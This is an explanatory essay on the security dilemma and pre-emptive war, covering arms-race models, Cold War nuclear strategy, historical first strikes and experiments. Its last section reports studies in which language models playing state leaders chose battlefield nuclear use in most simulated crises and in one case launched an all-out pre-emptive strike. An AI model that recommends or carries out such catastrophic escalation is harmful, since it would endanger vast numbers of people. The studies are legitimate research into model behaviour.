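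Jervis's offence-defence balance helps to explain why *k* differs from one period to another. If a small amount of defence cancels a large amount of offence, governments can safely keep their reaction mild. Jervis is not surprised that Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914, when leaders believed that attacking had the advantage. Richardson added up the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase grew almost exactly in step with the total, as it should when *k* is larger than *a*. But this fit rests on only four yearly increases, and many other causes would produce much the same pattern.

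### Whether greedy states do all the work

The American political scientist Randall Schweller objected in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996) that states would have nothing to fear if none of them wanted to attack. He returned to the subject in *The logic and illogic of the security dilemma and contemporary realism* (2010). He argued that nobody would think about security in a world that had never known crime, and that states arm because some states really are predators. In his view, the great wars of modern history began with states that wanted more than safety, which would make the security dilemma a minor consequence of greed.

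Richardson's equations support part of this objection. If *g* is zero and *k* is smaller than *a*, both sides' arms dwindle to nothing, however frightened they were at the start. Something has to keep the fear alive, but it can be small, so greed may start the process while fear accounts for most of the resulting arms. With *a* at 1 and *k* at 0.99, a grievance of only 0.1 produces the same level of arms, 10, as a grievance of 1 does when *k* is 0.9.

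Glaser replied to Schweller in the 1990s that uncertainty about a neighbour's motives is enough to make a state afraid. The state can reasonably suspect its neighbour of greed when the suspicion is false. Even perfect knowledge of the neighbour's present motives would not remove the fear, because governments change and, as Jervis also argues, leaders cannot bind their successors to a peaceful policy. Glaser added that fear affects greedy states too. A state that would like more territory, but not enough to fight for it, may fight if it also comes to feel unsafe.

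This is a good answer to the claim that real predators are necessary, but it does not show that uncertainty alone has often produced serious conflict. Schweller could reply that states have usually feared their neighbours for good reason. A long peace should also make security seekers less suspicious, unless each keeps doing things that renew the other's fear.

### Whether anyone can measure the balance

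Jervis's theory is hard to test if nobody can tell whether attack or defence has the advantage. He admits that the experts were wrong about this before both world wars. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts at first thought that defenders had regained the advantage because a $20,000 missile could destroy a half-million-dollar tank, but further study made them doubt this. Judging the balance by who won would not solve the problem, because the theory would then use a war's result to identify its cause, and no result could disprove it.

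In 1998, Glaser and another American political scientist, Chaim Kaufmann, defined the offence-defence balance as the ratio of the attacker's cost of taking territory to the defender's cost of holding it. If an attacker needs forces costing 300 to defeat forces costing 100, the ratio is three to one in favour of defence. They assumed that both sides use their forces as well as possible, so that bad generalship doesn't distort the result. In principle, the balance can then be measured before a war begins. But this measure leaves out what leaders believe about the balance, and Jervis's account of 1914 depends on leaders who were badly mistaken about it.

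Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects the idea that the balance matters so much. He argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. His explanation is structural realism, the theory that states behave as they do mainly because there is no authority above them. But competition varies even though that absence is constant. The United States and Japan limited their fleets in the 1920s and were at war in 1941, with no world government at either date. Something else must explain the change, whether the balance, the aims of Japan's leaders or both.

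### Tang's narrower definition

The political scientist Shiping Tang thinks much of the confusion comes from using the term too loosely. In *The Security Dilemma* (2009), he reserves it for cases where no authority stands above the parties, neither side has malign intentions, and both accumulate power that could be used to attack. If either side wants conquest, the conflict does not count as a security dilemma, even if both are afraid. This definition would answer part of Schweller's complaint, because it rules out using the security dilemma to explain a war that a predator started. Some of the dispute over whether the Cold War was a security dilemma also depends on whether one accepts a definition like Tang's.

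Booth and Wheeler instead define the dilemma as having to act without knowing what the rival intends, so it exists even if he later turns out to be an aggressor. They give the example of the British government in the mid-1930s, which did not know whether confronting Germany would provoke it or whether accepting its rearmament would give Germany a dangerous lead. Tang's definition excludes this case, because Hitler wanted conquest. It is better for explaining afterwards why a conflict happened, but it would not have helped the British ministers, who had to choose a policy before they could know whether it applied.

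## States as Hobbes's armed men, and the Cold War

Hobbes expected some readers to doubt that people had ever lived in a state of nature, so in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* he gave kings as an example. He wrote that kings are always "in the state and posture of gladiators" towards one another (Standard Ebooks text), with forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries.

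But Hobbes thought this kind of war easier to bear than war between individuals, because kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects". A king who arms against foreigners also punishes thieves at home, so a farmer can safely plant an orchard. It is hard for a state to provide this protection without armed force. The Australian scholar Hedley Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, noted that governments that agreed to disarm completely would still keep enough armed men to maintain order at home. Their neighbours would then worry about those men.

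### How states differ from people

Bull argued that states can live without a common power more comfortably than people can, because states are harder to destroy and some are much safer than others.

On the first point he cited the Dutch philosopher Spinoza, who observed that a person has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, while a state can always keep somebody on watch. He also cited the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who held that war never consists of a single blow and that a defeated state may recover. Unlike a man killed in his bed, France could recover from its defeat by Prussia in 1871 and fight Germany again in 1914.

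In Hobbes's state of nature, the weakest man can kill the strongest by plotting against him, but Belgium could not have destroyed Germany that way. Great powers and islands have usually been safer than small countries on the main invasion routes.

*The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, an article on Hobbes and international order, adds that states can find out more about each other's plans than individuals can, and so should feel less pressure to pre-empt. An army takes weeks to assemble and spies can count the troop trains, but nobody can see a neighbour deciding to commit murder.

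Gauthier argued in *The Logic of Leviathan* that nuclear weapons were removing these differences. A state with enough of them can destroy the strongest country in an afternoon, so states become about as vulnerable to one another as Hobbes's individuals. Bull thought this objection premature, because most states still could not destroy one another in a single attack and those with nuclear weapons had not all become equally vulnerable. Bull's point still holds for most pairs of states, but Gauthier was right about the United States and the Soviet Union.

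If nuclear-armed states are like people in the state of nature, they would seem to need the same remedy. Gregory Kavka examined this argument for a world government in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). Bull argued that nuclear weapons had not pushed states towards one. People form a commonwealth partly to resist outsiders, and mankind as a whole has none. He thought the fear of death had instead kept the nuclear powers in the posture of gladiators, and that many people had come to see their vulnerability as a guarantee of peace.

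Equal vulnerability makes Hobbes's individuals attack each other, so it is odd that it should keep states at peace. *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought* (Jaede, 2015) also suggests that equality of power could help states live peacefully, although it has the opposite effect on individuals. In the nuclear case, this is probably because a ruined state can still strike back. A man killed in his sleep can't retaliate, but a government that destroys its rival's cities may lose its own an hour later if some of the rival's weapons survive.

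### Why vulnerable bombers rewarded striking first

The Cold War lasted from the late 1940s until about 1990, and the American and Soviet armies never met in battle. It was still a war by Hobbes's definition, because both sides stood ready to fight. In the late 1950s, for example, the United States spent about a tenth of its national output on defence, and American schoolchildren practised sheltering under their desks.

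In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that a country deters attack only with the weapons that would survive one. He worked at RAND and had studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. He disagreed with the many people in the 1950s who assumed that nuclear weapons made a major war impossible simply because they were so terrible.

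The crews of the surviving bombers would then need to receive an order to retaliate, have enough fuel to reach the enemy, get past enemy fighters and missiles, and destroy their targets despite the enemy's shelters. If each bomber had a 50% chance of surviving the attack and a 50% chance of completing each of these four steps, only about three in a hundred would succeed. Even a fleet that looked overwhelming before the attack might therefore fail to deter it.

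How much a first strike achieves depends on how many weapons one bomb can destroy. Suppose each side has 100 bombers, parked ten to an airfield, and a bomber sent against an airfield has an 80% chance of destroying everything on it. If A sends two bombers to each of B's ten airfields, an airfield has only a 4% chance of surviving. A uses 20 bombers, and B is left with about four. The table compares this with other kinds of force, again giving each warhead an 80% chance of destroying its target:

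| Forces on each side | Attacker uses | Attacker has left | Victim has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bombers on ten airfields | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| 100 missiles in separate silos, one warhead each | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 missiles in separate silos, ten warheads each | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| 100 missiles on submarines that nobody can find | None | 100 | 100 |

With bombers, each side has a strong reason to strike first and to fear that the other will. With single-warhead missiles in separate silos, an attacker uses up his own missiles and still leaves his victim with 20. But putting ten warheads on each missile makes the numbers the same as for bombers again, because one successful warhead then destroys ten enemy warheads.

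Both superpowers built second-strike forces. The first American submarine with long-range nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and the Soviet Union had a comparable fleet by the end of the decade. They also put land-based missiles in concrete silos. In Schelling's model, submarines and silos reduced the advantage of striking first, so each side could tolerate more suspicion of the other without attacking.

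Wohlstetter's advice could also be used to justify building a much larger force. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article that borrowed his title, agreed that a deterrent must survive the first blow, and concluded that it had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". But a force so large that its remnants could win a war might, if used first, leave the enemy unable to retaliate, and Soviet planners could reasonably worry about that whatever the Americans intended.

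Both sides also put several warheads on each missile in the 1970s, which made land-based missiles tempting targets again. But a first strike was still unattractive overall. In the third row of the table, the victim's four surviving missiles carry 40 warheads, enough to destroy 40 cities, and both superpowers also had submarines.

### Firing on warning

A government can also save its silo missiles from destruction by launching them before the enemy's warheads arrive. Under this policy, called launch on warning, it fires as soon as its satellites and radars indicate an attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than fifteen minutes, so leaders would have only a few minutes to decide.

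If the warning system works, an attacker will hit empty silos and gain nothing from surprise. But a government that relies on launching on warning again has a reason to hurry, because missiles it doesn't fire at once may be lost. Submarines had largely removed that reason. Unlike a bomber, a long-range nuclear missile also cannot be called back.

Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had given more explicit accounts of accidental war than analysts had. Analysts later had real events to study. On 9 November 1979, live screens at the American warning centre mistakenly showed a training exercise as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

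How believable an alarm is depends on whether it comes in quiet times or in a crisis. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack and gives one false alarm a year on average. If the chance of a real attack this year is one in a thousand, only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine, and an officer should assume the machine is wrong. But suppose that in a crisis he puts the chance of an attack this week at 10%. The chance of a false alarm in a week is about 2%, so by his estimate an alarm now has about an 85% chance of being genuine. His fear has made false alarms far more believable, even though the system is as accurate as before.

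### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect its revolutionary government, which the United States had tried to overthrow the year before by backing Cuban exiles who invaded the island. He also wanted to offset the American lead in nuclear weapons. The United States had roughly eight times as many warheads, and some of its missiles were in Turkey, close to the Soviet border.

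An American spy plane photographed the Cuban sites on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy's military chiefs recommended bombing them. But the general who would have commanded the attack told Kennedy that it would destroy, at best, about 90% of the known missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead.

Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, expected an American attack within three days. On the night of 26 October he urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded, calling this legitimate self-defence. This was a clear case of what Hobbes called anticipation. Khrushchev replied after the crisis that such a strike would have started a thermonuclear world war.

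The next day, 27 October, an American spy plane strayed over Siberia. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. The same day, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to an officer who was aboard, the captain thought war might already have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, but his fellow officers calmed him. Some other Soviet veterans doubt this account.

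Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove the American missiles from Turkey.

The crisis is good evidence that fear of attack can push people towards attacking. It is also evidence against the idea that a large first-strike advantage makes war likely, since the United States had a very large one and did not use it. Kennedy could probably have destroyed most of the Soviet Union's long-range weapons, but he could not be sure of destroying them all. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later wrote that political leaders would regard the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophe.

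In his comparison, Hobbes also treats a state as one person with one will. In October 1962, the decision whether to fight might have fallen to a Soviet submarine captain who had lost contact with Moscow and knew much less than Khrushchev about the chances of peace.

### Able Archer and the dispute over 1983

In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began an operation called RYaN, from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. They told their officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing one. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, his colleagues in London had to count the lighted windows in government buildings at night and watch the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. Many officers did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow could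 then treat the reports as grounds for concern.

RYaN weakens the argument that states are safer than individuals because they have better information. Spies may reassure a government that is open to reassurance, but if it asks them only for evidence of danger, they will probably supply it.

US-Soviet relations were already bad in 1983. In March President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a plan for missile defences. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Later that month a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles and correctly reported a false alarm. NATO was also about to place new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

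In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staffs practised the procedures for going from conventional to nuclear war. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed the unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. If he had advised the opposite, Soviet commanders would have seen American forces preparing for action during a rehearsal for nuclear war.

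Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. A secret 1990 review for the White House, released in 2015, took the fear seriously and concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on "a hair trigger". Yet in 1984 American intelligence agencies had judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and that their warnings of war were largely meant to influence Western opinion. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles similarly argued, using records from the Soviet Union's allies, that Soviet officers recognised Able Archer as an exercise and that RYaN was still far from a working system in 1983.

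The sceptics seem to have the better case about that week. A higher alert for some aircraft is a natural precaution during a rival's exercise, and historians have found no order to prepare a pre-emptive strike. But RYaN is hard to explain unless some Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack at some point.

Reagan had not expected to frighten anybody. He wrote in his diary that November that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them no one intended to attack. His surprise fits Butterfield's point that people who know they mean no harm struggle to understand why others fear them.

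### Whether the Cold War was a security dilemma

If the two superpowers had wanted only to be safe, better understanding might have ended the Cold War decades earlier. After the Soviet archives began to open, Robert Jervis, who had done much to explain the security dilemma, concluded in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001) that the dilemma explains only part of the conflict.

Jervis doubted that either superpower would have accepted the status quo even if it had felt safe. Soviet leaders expected communism to replace capitalism and wanted to help it along, while American leaders hoped the Soviet system would change or collapse. Each side's beliefs about how societies should be run themselves threatened the other. A Soviet promise never to invade Western Europe would have been welcome, but it would not have reassured an American who feared communist parties there. Nor could an American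 promise not to attack have made Soviet rule popular in Poland.

Jervis considered calling the Cold War a "deep" security dilemma, since each side felt insecure and made the other feel insecure. But he thought the root of the conflict was a clash of social systems, and that it could not truly end until Soviet aims changed. The order of events supports him, since the Cold War ended after Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, gave up the struggle against capitalism and allowed communist governments in Eastern Europe to fall. But Gorbachev might not have dared to do so if he had expected an American attack, so declining fear may have helped to change Soviet aims.

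Bull thought Hobbes's argument implied a third possibility. If two states each seek safety through superior power, they cannot both succeed, however well they understand each other. Their interests conflict even if neither wants anything the other has. This is gloomier than the assumption, shared by many writers who warn about arms races, that states would stop racing if they perceived each other more accurately.

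The security dilemma describes the arms race better than the whole Cold War. Missile submarines could keep both sides safe at once, but not if each also wanted to be able to destroy the other's missiles. A clash of social systems explains why the superpowers were enemies, but not why they built tens of thousands of warheads.

### The arsenals at their peak and now

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, whose figures now run to the start of 2026. Most of the fall came in the 1990s. By January 2026 there were about 12,187:

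| Country | Warheads, including retired ones |
|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 |
| United States | 5,042 |
| China | 620 |
| France | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 |
| India | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the number available for use rose by roughly 130 during 2025, to about 9,745. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these are on missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

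New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but kept respecting the limits, and later offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. President Donald Trump rejected the offer and called for a new and better treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. When the six months ended, the governments were not in dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

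On 19 November 2026, Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces that sentence to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks. China has always refused to join talks on three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

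China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, and American and Chinese planners could easily see the same weapons differently. China has loaded missiles into large new fields of silos and is developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda think the apparent purpose is a stronger second-strike force, which need not threaten anyone who has no plan to attack China. But American advocates of a larger arsenal cite the Chinese build-up as a reason to deploy more warheads, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), published by the Swedish research institute SIPRI. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argues that the Trump administration would be right to load extra warheads onto existing missiles. This would be a move from the second row towards the third in the table of forces above, and would give China more reason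 to fear for its silos.

When New START ended, the two sides also lost the official figures that each had to declare about its deployed forces. France announced in 2026 that it would increase its arsenal and stop publishing its size, and Britain had already stopped publishing the size of its own. Governments that know less about one another's weapons have to rely more on suspicion.

### The fighting elsewhere

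The Cold War was a war without fighting only between the United States and the Soviet Union, and even they fought over Korea in the early 1950s, when Soviet pilots secretly flew against Americans. The American government knew, but both sides kept quiet because neither wanted a larger war.

There was still a great deal of fighting during the Cold War. The Korean War, in which Chinese troops fought Americans, killed more than two million people, and estimates of deaths in the Vietnam War range from over one million to more than three million. The superpowers also armed opposing sides in Angola, Afghanistan and other places. These wars had local causes, and some would have happened without the Cold War, but outside weapons and money made many of them longer and deadlier.

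Hobbes argued that armed kings at least protect the industry of their subjects. During the Cold War, this was true for farmers in Kansas and, after Stalin's death, for most people in Russia, but not for farmers in Korea or Vietnam. The political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested in 1965 that the safety of the superpowers may even have made smaller wars more likely, because if both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can take greater risks at lower levels of violence.

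Nuclear weapons have not always prevented direct fighting between states that have them. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kashmir in 1999 and again, briefly, in May 2025. SIPRI reports that in the 2025 conflict India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation. But a Pakistani commander watching those attacks would have had to judge, perhaps within minutes, whether India was trying to destroy his country's nuclear weapons before it could use them.

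## How often fear alone has caused a first strike

Many governments have feared a surprise attack, but few have started a war for that reason. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for such wars in a standard list of 67 wars between states since 1816. He counted a war as pre-emptive if the attacker fought mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon, which excludes preventive wars and wars for land or prestige. Only three of the 67 qualified: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

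In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) counted preventive wars as well and reached a much higher best estimate, 29% of 79 wars between 1816 and 1997. If a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it, Lindley assumed that the attacker acted out of fear. These attackers had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, while attackers who wanted to change the existing order were usually at least twice as strong as their victims. This suggests that fear can drive states to take desperate risks. But Lindley inferred a government's motive from the kind of state it led, and a contented state may also attack to defend its honour or help an ally.

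Both counts depend on unreliable records. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz checked a later version of the list and concluded that more than 30% of its 95 wars needed corrections to who took part, who started the war, who won, or whether it was a war at all. Only three wars were counted as pre-emptive, so reclassifying one of them would change that number by a third.

### Germany and Russia in 1914

Baliga and Sjöström quote the strategist Fred Iklé, who thought that each power mobilised and attacked in 1914 mainly because it feared that the enemy would otherwise strike a decisive blow first. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, and Russia called up its whole army in response. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later.

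The political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder traced this fear to a widespread faith in attack, which they called the cult of the offensive. Snyder argued in 1984 that general staffs favoured offensive plans partly because such plans brought armies money, prestige and freedom from civilian control. Van Evera argued the same year that leaders who believed in attack also believed that a few days' head start could decide a war, so they mobilised early. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready. The plan required troops to seize the Belgian railway centre of Liège within days, so Germany could not mobilise and then wait.

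The historian Fritz Fischer argued in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) that Germany's leaders had accepted war as a way to dominate Europe. His evidence included a September 1914 list of war aims, among them French iron ore and control over Belgium. His critics replied that the list dates from a month after the war began, so it may not show why Germany started fighting. The political scientist Keir Lieber argued in 2007 that German generals had doubted for years that they could win quickly. If so, they chose war without much confidence in the offensive.

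Germany's behaviour at the end of July also counts against pre-emption. Its leaders delayed mobilisation until Russia had mobilised, so that Russia would look like the aggressor. They also worried that Russia's rearmament programme would make it much stronger by 1917. Fear of losing a few days helps to explain why Russia mobilised so fast and why nobody could stop the crisis, but Germany's decision looks more like a preventive attack, a bid for power, or both.

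### China in 1950

The Korean War was nearly four months old when China entered it. By early October, American-led troops had driven the North Korean army out of South Korea and were about to pursue it towards the Chinese border on the Yalu River. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, then told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops entered North Korea. Many American officials thought he was bluffing. The Americans went in, and on 19 October Chinese troops secretly began to cross the Yalu.

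In *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960), an early American account, Allen Whiting explained China's decision to enter the Korean War mainly by its fear for its own security. Using Chinese sources that became available later, Chen Jian argued in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994) that Mao Zedong also wanted to keep revolutionary enthusiasm alive at home and increase China's influence in Asia.

China also may not have expected an attack soon. President Truman did not plan to invade China. Mao worried that an American army on the Yalu would tie down Chinese troops for years and could attack at any time, which is a reason for a preventive war. China also joined a war that others had started, so this case provides little evidence about whether fear can break a peace.

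### Israel in 1967

In May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. In response, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his army into Sinai, told the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. These steps frightened Israel, which called up its reserves. The reservists included so many of its workers that Israel could not keep them mobilized for long without crippling the economy.

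Striking first gave Israel a real advantage, since its pilots destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft on 5 June. Yet the Egyptian threat may have been less immediate than it looked. Egyptian generals had prepared an air attack for late May, but Nasser called it off. American intelligence thought that Egypt's deployments were defensive and that Israel would win even if its neighbours attacked on several fronts. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said in 1982 that the troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that "we decided to attack him".

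This is still the best of the three examples, because Israel's leaders had good reason to be afraid in June 1967, whatever Nasser intended. But they also wanted to reopen the straits and to show their neighbours that closing them had consequences. On a strict reading, fear of an imminent attack alone may not have been enough to start any of the wars on Reiter's list.

### Why pre-emptive wars are rare, and what follows

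Reiter thought that the political consequences of attacking first often deter governments. Israel's next war is an example. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Prime Minister Golda Meir knew that Egypt and Syria were going to attack that day. Her chief of staff wanted to bomb Syria first, but she refused because she thought the United States might not help a country that had started the war. Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days of fighting, but American weapons soon arrived.

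Bargaining theory gives another reason. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that the advantage of striking first seldom outweighs the losses from war. Conscience may matter too. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, moral aversion to starting a war was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly after 1945. But conscience is hard to separate from political self-interest, because a government that attacks first may lose allies because they think it has done wrong.

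Reiter's count gives the share of wars that began with pre-emption, not the likelihood that a frightened government will attack. If governments expected an imminent attack in 60 crises and struck first in three, the rate would be 5%. If they expected an attack in only six crises and struck first in three, the rate would be 50%. The count also gives every war the same weight, although the First World War killed about nine million soldiers and many wars on the list killed a few thousand.

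Suspicion can also lead to war more slowly. Baliga and Sjöström describe how Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio Valley in the 1750s, each hoping to establish a claim to the land. Their forces clashed, and neither government felt able to back down. China and India similarly pushed soldiers into disputed border regions before their 1962 war. Neither war counts as a pre-emptive attack, but mutual distrust helped cause both. *The Past and Future of War*, however, argues that states have fought mainly for standing, which Hobbes called glory, and that security comes second.

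The rarity of first strikes is compatible with Hobbes's definition of war, which requires only a known readiness to fight. Two states may spend decades in that condition because each is too well armed for the other to attack. But the record is also evidence against his claim that anticipation is the most reasonable protection, at least for states, because most governments that feared their neighbours built forts, found allies or waited.

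Peace between armed states is also weak evidence that deterrence works, since perhaps neither side wanted to attack. It doesn't prove that the danger was small, either. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons for 77 years without using them on each other. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 1% every year, they would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding one for that long. At 4% a year, that chance would have been only about 4%, so the record makes a danger that high unlikely.

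### Isolating fear in the laboratory

Historians can rarely separate fear from ambition, but experimenters can remove most of what an attacker might gain. Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi did this in *Preemptive Strike* (2013). In their game, each of two players could pay a small sum to make the other lose a larger one and the power to strike. The attacker gained no money. In a comparison condition, only one player could strike and so had nothing to fear. Players attacked much more often when both could strike, which suggests they attacked from fear rather than spite. They may also have found it easier to justify harming somebody who could have harmed them.

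*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added weapons to an earlier game of this kind, in which up to 80% of players had struck although they could not profit by it. In the new game, 228 students in Australia played in pairs for 12 rounds. Each round, a student earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost everything earned so far and 90% of later earnings, and could not strike back. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both. In a last round, students could strike with rockets from the round before.

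| Condition | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 29 | 13 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

When rockets were visible, every strike came from a player who was ahead. In 17 pairs one player got ahead, and in nine of these the leader struck immediately. In the other 12 pairs both players bought a rocket in every round and nobody struck. Each of those students spent AU$12 on weapons that only kept the two sides level, which is close to Hobbes's war without fighting.

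Hiding the rockets made attacks much rarer, because an attacker could not know whether he was ahead. In 16 of the hidden pairs, one player had more rockets than the other, and none of those pairs fought. One of the three strikes was a mistake, as the student later admitted.

In the trading condition, the two players could also share AU$7 each round if they agreed on how to divide it. A strike ended the trade, so the attacker lost future income. Nearly all pairs who stayed at peace split the money evenly, and the player with the head start did not get a noticeably better deal.

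Fear is probably not the whole explanation for the strikes. A player who was one rocket ahead after the first round could pay AU$1.50 to end the race, or up to AU$11 to keep buying rockets until the end. An early strike might therefore have been a way to save money. Three of the 13 attackers in the visible condition struck in the last round, when they had no later rounds to worry about. The victims lost only a little money and never learned who had attacked them, so the game leaves out most of the political consequences that restrained Golda Meir.

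### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used three language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in place of human players. The models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for giving ground.

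All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer, with only three. Gemini chose one deliberately. The other two happened when random accidents built into Payne's rules escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2.

Gemini's scenario was built around the fear of a first strike. Gemini was told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. It is hardly surprising that Gemini attacked after this briefing. It struck on the fourth turn, giving as its reason that "the window for preemptive action is closing".

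In the same scenario, Claude pulled its forces back. It reasoned that the intelligence had large gaps and that acting on it might start the war Claude was trying to prevent. By the fourth turn it had described the crisis as a security dilemma. Gemini became less aggressive in response, and Claude then gradually escalated and won.

Payne's rules make it hard to tell fear from ambition. The side that escalated further in a turn usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate even without fear. Deadlines also affected escalation. GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons and lost to both rivals when games had no fixed deadline, but it used them in every game with a deadline and won three-quarters of those.

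*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game, in which two models chose each round whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Of 80 basic games, 65% ended in an attack, nearly always in the first round. The share was 81% with three players, 100% when the models knew which round would be the last, and 42.5% when they could message each other. GPT-5 attacked in almost every game, while Claude never attacked in the basic version.

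The models also wrote down their reasons. In one game, GPT-5 wrote that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst result, which is much like Hobbes's case for anticipation. But Chupilkin's payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, so either greed or fear would be a reason to attack. Chupilkin classed 28% of the written reasons in the basic games, about 186, as precautionary or pre-emptive. The models attacked only 79 times, so they often gave such reasons without attacking.

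*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use than Payne did. It gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked for a single recommendation in each. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, though they recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Part of the difference arises because Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns with two decisions per turn. If models chose nuclear use in only 2% of decisions, nearly half of such games would still include it.

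Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of fear more directly by adding a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Nuclear threats and attacks together became four to eight percentage points more common in three of the eight models, with no clear change in the other five. Changing the country made a larger difference. Models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

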